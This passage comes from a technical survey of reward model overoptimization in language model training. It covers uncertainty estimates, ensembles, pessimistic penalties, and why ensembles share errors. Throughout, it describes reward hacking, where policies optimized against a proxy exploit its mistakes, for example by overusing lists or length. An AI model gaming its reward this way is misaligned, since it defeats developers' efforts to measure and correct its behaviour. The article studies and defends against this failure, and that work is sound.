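The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In one small example with an effective horizon of 10, it allowed reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another, it allowed reversals of up to 5.58, although the world model ranked all the compared policies correctly.

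The formula is even harder to apply to a world model in practice. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot with continuous joint angles. The formula also requires the largest error over all states and actions, including untested ones, which a held-out average doesn't provide. The measure of error is also often too strict for models that predict a single next state. If the predicted position of a robot's hand is off by a millimeter, the model has assigned all its probability to the wrong state, so $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon is only $1 + \varepsilon$, even though most such errors would do little harm.

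An optimizer also may not find a reversed pair even if one exists. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), counts a proxy as hackable only if fully optimizing it produces a policy worse than the reference policy. Many harmless reversals don't meet that condition.

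### What an average accuracy check can miss

Average accuracy is still useful for comparing proxies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the policy optimized against it was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. The proxies in this study differed mainly in random label noise, so accuracy may predict less when proxies have different systematic biases.

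An average can also hide failures in the cases that optimization makes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) found this in Robometer, a visual reward model for robots. Its success score separated good from bad behavior well overall but had a weakness involving the wrong object. Optimizing against that score could raise both the task success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures, so even the true success rate, measured after optimization, would have looked reassuring.

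A larger test set drawn from the original model helps only slowly. In the example with one odd response per thousand, a random sample of 400 responses has a 67% chance of containing no odd ones. If best-of-1,000 selection chose each of the 400 from a separate set of candidates, about 250 would be odd. To find out whether a reward model is accurate enough to optimize, a developer should therefore have people judge the responses that the optimizer selects, and repeat the check whenever the optimization becomes stronger.

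## Do uncertainty estimates show when a reward model is wrong?

People are slow to judge responses, and an optimizer may consider millions of them, so researchers have looked for a number they can compute for each response that rises when the reward model's score is likely to be wrong. A Gaussian process emulator already provides such a number, its variance, but a neural reward model needs an extra method to produce one.

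### Ensembles

The most common method is an ensemble. If its $K$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1$ to $r_K$, the mean and variance are:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \hat\mu)^2$$

Each ensemble member is like one of the emulator curves that still fit the data. The members should agree where the comparisons determine the reward, but they can differ elsewhere. The analogy is loose because the members are not samples from a stated probability distribution.

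Variance estimates from a small ensemble are also imprecise. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives their typical relative error as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for an ensemble of $K$ members, which is 71% for five members and still 32% for twenty.

The spread also widens when the members' scores differ by a constant, even though this changes no prediction. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, addresses this with a training penalty that keeps each member's scores centered near zero.

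Early work used ensembles. Coste and colleagues trained several complete reward models and found that combining them reduced overoptimization. Training that many complete models takes a lot of compute, so others shared most of the network between ensemble members and trained only small separate parts. Zhai and colleagues objected that these members turn out too similar, and added a training term to keep them different.

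### The variance of a linear reward head

Most reward models end in a linear layer, often called the head. The earlier layers turn a prompt and response into a list of features $z$, and the head uses a list of weights $\theta$ to compute the score $r = \theta^\top z$. If the features are fixed and only the head's weights are uncertain, the reward model is a Bayesian linear model, and we can derive the variance of the score in a few steps.

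Give the weights a normal prior with mean zero and covariance $I/\lambda$. A comparison between a preferred response with features $z_i^+$ and a rejected one with features $z_i^-$ depends on the weights only through $\theta^\top d_i$, where $d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$. If the model gives the actual pick a probability of $p_i$, the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood is $p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$. Adding up the comparisons and the prior gives

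$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

The Laplace approximation replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there, so its covariance is $H^{-1}$. The variance of a weighted sum $\theta^\top z$ is then

$$u(z)^2 = z^\top H^{-1} z$$

Suppose there are two features and $\lambda = 1$. In 100 training comparisons, the responses differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, and the model gives each pick a probability near 50%. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of $H$, so the diagonal entries are 26 and 1. The estimated reward for a response with features $(2, 0)$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4/26}$, or 0.39. For a response with features $(0, 2)$, the standard deviation is 2, because the comparisons contain no information about the second weight.

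This is the emulator's variance in another form. If people reported numerical differences in reward instead of picks, with noise variance $v$, the formula would be algebraically identical to $k_{**} - \mathbf{k}_*^\top(K+vI)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$, where the covariance between two inputs is the inner product of their features divided by $\lambda$.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formula but builds the matrix from the features of single responses instead of differences. This can change the uncertainty estimate a lot. Suppose both responses in each of 100 pairs are polite, so a politeness feature equals 1 for all of them. The difference in that feature is always zero, so the comparisons provide no information about how much politeness is worth. With $\lambda =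 1$ and no other features, the variance of the politeness weight stays at 1 with the matrix of differences but falls to 1/201 with the matrix of single responses.

Zhang and colleagues tested their version during reinforcement learning, with a larger gold reward model in place of human judges. On both of their datasets, the uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score grew. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three smaller reward models, with a similar total number of parameters, did not rise steadily on the summarization dataset. This is encouraging, but uncertainty and error can both grow simply because training moves the policy away from its starting point, so the trend doesn't establish that the estimate can identify the bad responses at a given point in training.

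Both versions also take the features as given, so if the earlier layers give a bad response the features of a good one, the head's variance will be low.

### Uncertainty in adapter weights

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues included uncertainty about the inner layers in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024). Their reward model used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a network's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. These matrices have few enough parameters for a Laplace approximation to be practical.

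The score is nearly linear in the adapter weights close to their trained values, so its variance is approximately $g^\top \Sigma\, g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to those weights and $\Sigma$ is their approximate posterior covariance. The gradient plays the same role as the linear head's features, so the score is again approximately a Gaussian process.

The test used a reward model of only 70 million parameters and up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. When responses were selected by the ordinary score, the gold score eventually fell as selection became stronger. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty reduced this decline considerably, and penalties based on variance and standard deviation worked about equally well.

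### Prediction error on the reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, took a different approach, which needs neither an ensemble nor a posterior distribution. They freeze the reward model and train a second network to predict its internal features, using ordinary responses from the language model. For a new response, the uncertainty is the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones:

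$$\alpha(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the frozen reward model's output at an inner layer and $P$ is the prediction of that output. $P$ should be accurate for responses like those in its training data and inaccurate for unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning researchers had used such errors as a bonus to make agents explore unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues subtract the errors instead and call the method caution.

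$P$ is an emulator of the reward model's internals, and $\alpha$ is the actual error of $P$ at one input. We can calculate $\alpha$ exactly because we can check $P$ against the reward model itself. But $\alpha$ measures how unusual a response is, and only indirectly how wrong the reward is, because $P$ is trained without human judgments.

Yu and colleagues prove that the method works in a simplified linear setting. They split a response's features into a familiar part, where the reward model is exactly right, and an unfamiliar part, which has no effect on the true reward. As N grows, the relative gap between penalized selection and always choosing the response with the highest true reward approaches zero, while ordinary best-of-N still falls short by a constant fraction.

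The result depends largely on the assumption that the unfamiliar part of a response can't make it better, which means that avoiding that part loses no quality. The setting also doesn't reproduce overoptimization, because ordinary best-of-N keeps improving with N, though more slowly than it could.

### From an uncertainty to a score

Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula.

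They give each response a probability distribution $p$ over its possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$, but pays a price of $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The response's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathrm{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\} = -\beta \log \mathrm{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

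To see why the two sides are equal, let $Z = \mathrm{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and let $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which is $p$ tilted toward low rewards. Solving for $r$ gives $r = -\beta\log(Q^*/p) - \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the adversary's total leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z$. The first term is zero when $Q = Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the minimum is $-\beta\log Z$.

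When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary leaves $p$ almost unchanged, so the score is close to the mean reward. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the lowest reward, so the score is close to the worst case. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the mean minus the variance penalty.

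If four members of an ensemble give a response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, the mean is 2 and the sample variance is 5.

| Price $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −23 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation until the adversary becomes powerful. When the penalty on the adversary is 0.1, the approximation gives a score far below every ensemble member's prediction. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is only enough to roughly estimate the distribution's mean and variance.

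Many developers instead use a lower bound, such as the mean minus two standard deviations. This bound follows from giving the adversary a fixed KL budget $\rho$ instead of a KL penalty. With a normal distribution, the lowest mean the adversary can reach is then $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$, so a budget of 2 corresponds to two standard deviations. Doubling a response's standard deviation doubles the reduction under the lower bound but quadruples it under the variance penalty.

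Developers subtract a penalty for uncertainty because they expect the optimizer to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The probability distribution itself doesn't require a penalty. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian argument with no adversary leads to the penalty formula with the signs reversed, so an uncertain response gets a bonus. For a normal distribution, the reversed formula is $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$.

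The size of the penalty also needs a justification. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the coefficient of the KL penalty that reinforcement learning already uses, so developers have one less number to tune. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes. Tuning $\beta$ may also compensate for variances that are too small or too large, so holding $\beta$ fixed makes accurate variances more important.

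### One worst case for all responses

Penalizing each response separately assumes that every score could be overestimated as much as possible at once, but these worst cases often contradict each other. For example, if one response is overrated only when the reward model gives politeness too much weight, and another only when it gives politeness too little, then at most one of them is overrated.

Zhang and colleagues' adversary must therefore choose one set of head weights for all responses. The penalty then depends on how the policy's average features compare with those of some reference responses, and it never exceeds the average of the penalties computed for each response separately. For example, suppose the policy produces two equally likely responses with features $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, and the reference features average zero. Each separate penalty could be large, but the joint penalty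 is zero because the policy's features also average zero.

They compared the resulting policies using human labels and GPT-4 judgments. On summarization, their joint method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in 75% of comparisons and lost in 18%. A method that used the same uncertainty to penalize each response won 50% and lost 30%. Part of the improvement came from the reference responses. When ordinary reinforcement learning also had them, the joint method won only 55% of comparisons and lost 39%. All these differences were smaller on a dialogue dataset, where the reference responses were of mixed quality.

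### How good are the estimates on a fixed benchmark?

*RewardUQ* compared four kinds of uncertainty estimator without any optimization. The first was an ensemble of 20 small heads on a shared network, and the second was an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters. The third switched off random parts of a single network 20 times and measured how much its implied rewards changed. The fourth was the Bayesian linear head, with the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ omitted to save computation. The training sets had 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and the test was RewardBench.

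Each method gives an interval around each response's score. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 60 of those 80 and 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Then 8% of its confident predictions are wrong, compared with 43% of the others, so its uncertainty would help decide which pairs to send to a person.

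The paper combines these counts into one score. If $w$ is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, $C_T$ the fraction that are confident and correct, and $C_F$ the fraction that are confident and wrong, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{C_T}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

The example gets $0.60/0.84 - 0.05/0.36$, or about 0.58. The best possible score is 1.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three training sets. The network's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Some models started from Qwen3, a family of general language models, and others from versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. The two methods that keep the network fixed and train only heads gained a lot from starting with the preference-trained versions.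 When they started from the general models, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and the switching-off method, both of which can adjust the inner layers.

This fits the mathematics of the linear head, whose variance means little if the features don't capture what people care about. It also suggests that many earlier comparisons of uncertainty methods partly measured the quality of the features, since they usually started from general models. Larger networks did better overall, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

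The predicted preference probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, typically within ten percentage points of the observed frequencies on average. The bounds on those probabilities also had small errors, usually below four points, although the error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest network. But this measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so a method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect score.

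The researchers left out optimization so they could study the estimates separately. RewardBench therefore can't show whether the intervals would still be reliable for the responses an optimizer selects.

### Selecting among 512 answers

Yu and colleagues tested caution under optimization. The three-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 generated up to 512 answers to each problem, and a small reward model trained on the OpenAssistant dataset scored them. They trained the feature predictor on at most 5,000 of Llama's answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. They scaled the reward and the penalty to have the same variance before combining them.

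The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

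On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as improving at every N they tried, although their table has a small fall from 82.6% to 81.1%. The result didn't depend on careful tuning, since final accuracy was 80% to 81% when the penalty had either 60% or 80% of the total weight.

Final accuracy depended on which features the second network had to predict. In a separate run, Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, as in the original exploration method. With 80% of the weight on the penalty, final accuracy was 74.9% with the random network's features, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's.

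The more accurate predictors were worse detectors. The two largest predictors had about half the error of the simpler ones on the features they were trained to match, but their final accuracy was 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of strange responses, so its error no longer helps identify them. Statisticians normally prefer the emulator with the smaller error, but here that would mean choosing a worse detector.

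### Why did the penalty do best alone?

On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1% accuracy, twice that of the combination. If the penalty measured only how far to trust the reward model's score, using it alone would be an odd strategy, because it would select the response with the most trustworthy score even if that score was low.

The strategy succeeds because typical answers are more often correct. The "best" figure for the reward model covers every N from 1 upward, and N = 1 means picking an answer at random. A random answer was therefore right at most about 17% of the time, and choosing the most typical of 512 did better. So the penalty served as a second measure of quality, and the reward model's scores had become so misleading that mixing them in made the selection worse. This is good evidence that typicality is a useful signal, but weaker evidence that it identifies the reward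 model's errors.

Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers, and their case studies suggest that this explains some of the benefit. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to put the final number after four hash signs. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required line first out of 1,000, and the combined score ranked it 996th. For another problem, a short, correct answer that followed the instruction rose from 976th to first. A rule that discards every answer without that line might produce part of the gain, but Yu and colleagues don't report comparing the penalty with one. Their other baselines were different ways of sampling or selecting answers.

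The weakness of the models also limits the result. The other two reward models tested on GSM8K had about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, and both were overoptimized too. A small reward model that prefers wordy answers makes crude mistakes, which tend to look unusual. A stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes but still misjudge answers that look ordinary, where the penalty would be low. Typicality would also be a poor guide on problems that the language model usually gets wrong, because the typical answer would be wrong.

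### When the right score depends on who continues

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, describe an error that these estimators aren't built to detect. A process reward model scores each step of a solution by predicting the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. Its training labels come from a language model that finishes the solution many times from that step. But the chance of success depends on which model does the finishing. If $r$ is the predicted chance, $q_1$ the true chance for the model that produced the labels, and $q_2$ the true chance for the model now in use, then

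$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Suppose the first model would succeed 80% of the time and the second only 50%. A reward model that predicts 80% has learned its training task perfectly, but its prediction is still 30 percentage points too high for the second model. More training data of the same kind would make it more certain of the 80% figure.

Qiao and colleagues found that when the model that produced the labels also finished the solutions, the errors were centered near zero on familiar kinds of problems but were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker model finished the solutions, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems.

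Their remedy uses an ensemble. It first gives more weight to members that seem reliable for the problem at hand, then shifts weight toward those that give low scores, using the same tilt as the adversary in Hahami and colleagues' formula. The shift lowers the combined score only if the members disagree. If they all predict 80%, any weighted average is also 80%.

### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

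Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative initial training led to more reward hacking. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model directly on human preferences, with a weak, medium or strong pull toward the original model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models, using accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. Their measure of cumulative damage was 31 for the weak pull, 43 for the medium and 146 for the strong.

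The experiment varied how closely the policy stayed to its starting point, so it doesn't test an uncertainty penalty. The same setting also controlled the KL penalty in the second stage, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. With only three runs, a perfectly increasing order would occur by chance one time in six.

The damage measure is also hard to trust. It divides the proxy and true rewards by their starting sizes, then adds up the amounts by which the proxy exceeds the true reward, ignoring negative differences. Sahoo and colleagues report that the difference was mostly negative and interpret this as the proxy overestimating performance, but by their definition a negative difference means the opposite. In the run with the weak pull, the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests that the starting accuracy in the denominator was zero. Such a run would score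 as nearly harmless almost regardless of what the policy did. The theoretical argument has a similar problem, because the proof in the appendix shows that a stronger pull makes responses more varied, while the explanation in the main text requires them to become less varied.

As the pull became stronger, the average distance between the responses and the reward models' training data fell slightly, from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This deserves a better experiment, because the researchers measured the distance before the second stage of training and the disagreement during it, so the two figures don't describe exactly the same responses. If the pattern holds, a developer would have judged the most conservative of the three policies the safest by distance but the riskiest by disagreement.

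## Can several reward models agree and all be wrong?

Several reward models can agree and all be wrong, because models with similar training often make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant against the average score of five reward models, and about half of its answers ended up with lists. In the human preference data, lists appeared in only about 8% of responses, about equally often in the preferred and rejected ones. The ensemble had a shared error, one that all its members make, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it.

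### Early evidence from language reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement was a weak guide to error. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Every member started from the same pretrained language model but had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on a different random half of the data. To measure errors exactly, they took the labels from a reference model instead of people. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. In a separate test with human labels, training on the comparisons where the members disagreed most worked no better than training on random ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a starting model.

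Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two of the largest models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. An ensemble built on one pretraining run therefore understates how much the choice of reward model matters.

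Reward models from different pretraining runs still shared errors. The lists appeared even with an ensemble of such models. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded general quality, and became shorter, with fewer numbers, when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training responses, but that optimization moves responses into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

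### Shared and individual errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics. In the simplest version, $J$ reward models use the same scale, and model $j$ gives a response the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is the shared error and $u_j$ is the model's individual error. Both errors vary from response to response, average zero over the candidate responses, and are independent of each other. The formula leaves out constant errors, which don't affect best-of-N selection.

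The ensemble's average score has an error of $c$ plus the average of the individual errors. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and the ensemble's average. The two quantities are

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement between models doesn't measure the error they share, and averaging their predictions doesn't reduce it. Suppose the shared error of five models has a variance of 1, and each model's individual error has a variance of 0.1. Their average has an error variance of 1.02, and their expected disagreement is 0.08. If the two variances are swapped, the error variance falls to 0.3 while the expected disagreement rises to 0.8, so a developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would get the less accurate one.

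### Effective ensemble size

If each model's total error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the shared part has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and the individual part has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The first formula then becomes

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

The average of $n$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective ensemble size:

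$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, five models count as 1.7 independent ones and a hundred count as 2.0. The effective size can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many models a developer adds.

Researchers have measured this number mostly for panels of language models that vote on answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o, whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared how small open models and newer commercial ones judge which of two responses is better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a larger panel that checked labels for online shopping.

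| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges built from five open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 judges: GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 judges for shopping labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini.

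A larger effective size doesn't always mean better decisions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a panel of six leading and five weaker models had an effective size of 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. When they reversed 20% of the reference labels to simulate a failure shared by only some of the judges, the effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became much less reliable.

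The measure can also miss an improvement. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) added evidence from running a test suite to panels that judged computer code. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions with a one-vote margin.

### Why scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the ensemble's scores alone. Write $e_j$ for model $j$'s total error, and let $h$ be any function of the response that averages zero over the candidates. Add $h$ to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

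$$(q + h) + (e_j - h) = q + e_j = r_j$$

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic computed from the scores, including disagreement.

Suppose five reward models all give a long response 5 and a short one 3. The long response may be two points better, or the two may be equally good and every model may overrate length. The ten scores would be the same in both cases, and adding more models with the same bias would not help tell them apart. To do that, a developer needs an anchor (a source of truth outside the ensemble, such as a fresh human label) or a justified assumption about the form of the error.

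The algebra is the same as when a simulator's parameters are confounded with its discrepancy, because in both problems the data determine a sum but not its parts. With O'Hagan's simple machine, the sum is the real output, which is often what an engineer wants to predict. With an ensemble, the sum is only a score, and we don't know how much of it is true quality and how much is error. New observations also help more with an ensemble, because an accurate judgment of a response's quality reveals the ensemble's error on that response, whereas further measurements of the machine never separate its efficiency from the discrepancy.

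### How much error can selection exploit?

Suppose a system generates $K$ responses and returns the one with the highest average score from the ensemble. Leaving out any constant error for the prompt, Afrin and Shihab show that the winner's expected overestimate is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Here $v$ describes the spread of the error in the average score. The main assumption is that this error, $z$, is sub-Gaussian, so its extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. Formally, the average of $e^{\lambda z}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. The errors of different candidates don't have to be independent.

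The proof is short. For any positive $\lambda$, the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of all $K$ exponentials. Taking averages and logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{E}[\max z] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, which gives the bound. The winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this bound in expectation. A worse response can win only if its error exceeds the better response's error by at least the difference in their quality.

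Suppose each model's error is normal with variance 1 and the correlation is 0.5.

| Models | Bound with 32 candidates | Bound with 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 1.87 | 2.65 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates $K$, but adding models beyond the first few reduces it only slightly. The bound for 100 models selecting from 1,024 candidates is about the same as for one model selecting from 32.

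The measured variance of the errors can be too small to use as $v$. In the earlier example, where the model overrated one odd response in a thousand by 1 point, the error variance is about 0.001, which would give a bound of 0.12 for best-of-1,000 selection. But the average overestimate is 0.63, because selection picks an odd response 63% of the time. A valid $v$ for this error is about 0.07, which gives a bound of about 1.

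The result also holds for searches that use earlier scores to choose the next candidate, provided that, given the search's history, the errors still average zero and have the same limit on extreme values. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can break this condition because it can move responses to regions where the scores are no longer calibrated.

### How a noisy anchor imitates a shared error

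Researchers often measure an ensemble's errors against a stronger reward model. If this anchor outputs $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is its own error, the measured error of member $j$ is $e_j - \eta$ instead of $e_j$. Because $-\eta$ is added to every member's measured error, it looks exactly like an error the members share, and it cancels when their disagreement is calculated.

Suppose five models and the anchor all have independent errors with variance 1. Each model's error measured against the anchor then has variance 2, and any two of these measured errors have covariance 1, so their correlation appears to be 0.5. At that correlation, the five independent models would be counted as only about 1.7.

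A second anchor can remove this artifact. Let $\bar e$ be the error of the ensemble's average score, and let the anchors' errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ average zero and be independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. Then

$$\mathrm{E}[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

because all the other products average zero. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625. One anchor with noise variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

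It is hard to ensure that learned anchors make errors independent of the ensemble's. If both anchors overrate long responses by as much as the ensemble does, subtracting their scores removes the shared error and the ensemble looks sound. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they compared two evaluators. They found less reward hacking with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble than with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those data. The larger reward model probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

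### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab compared one reward model with a panel of four from three model families, using a fifth reward model, based on Llama, as the anchor. The panel's effective size was only about 1.5, although noise in the anchor may have made it look smaller than it was. With 32 responses per prompt from one small language model, the panel reduced the overestimate of the winning response from 1.19 to 0.80, but the winning response's shortfall from the best candidate fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. Responses from a second language model gave a similar pattern. These comparisons don't separate the effect of adding models from the effect of choosing these particular models.

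A second test did find a difference between the full ensemble and single models. It tried all 31 combinations of five reward models on school mathematics problems, whose final answers could be checked exactly, so the anchor had no noise. The average of all five models selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. That was 2.8 percentage points better than single models, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average. The model that generated the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

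Good anchors were also hard to find in the tests. Two reward models from different families ranked responses to open-ended prompts in somewhat opposite orders (rank correlation −0.21), so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality. On the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab tried to use the two-anchor method to guarantee a limit on the selection error. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017, so the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. A useful limit would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

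### How much do ensembles still help?

The strongest results in favor of ensembles come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and selected from up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, or 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Ranking each response by the lowest score any model gave it, or with a penalty for variance between the models' scores, prevented any visible overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, these methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced its performance a lot.

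These experiments probably understate the danger of shared errors, because any bias that the ensemble shared with the gold model didn't count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found smaller benefits from ensembles. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90.0% with an ensemble from five runs. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so all three figures may be too high.

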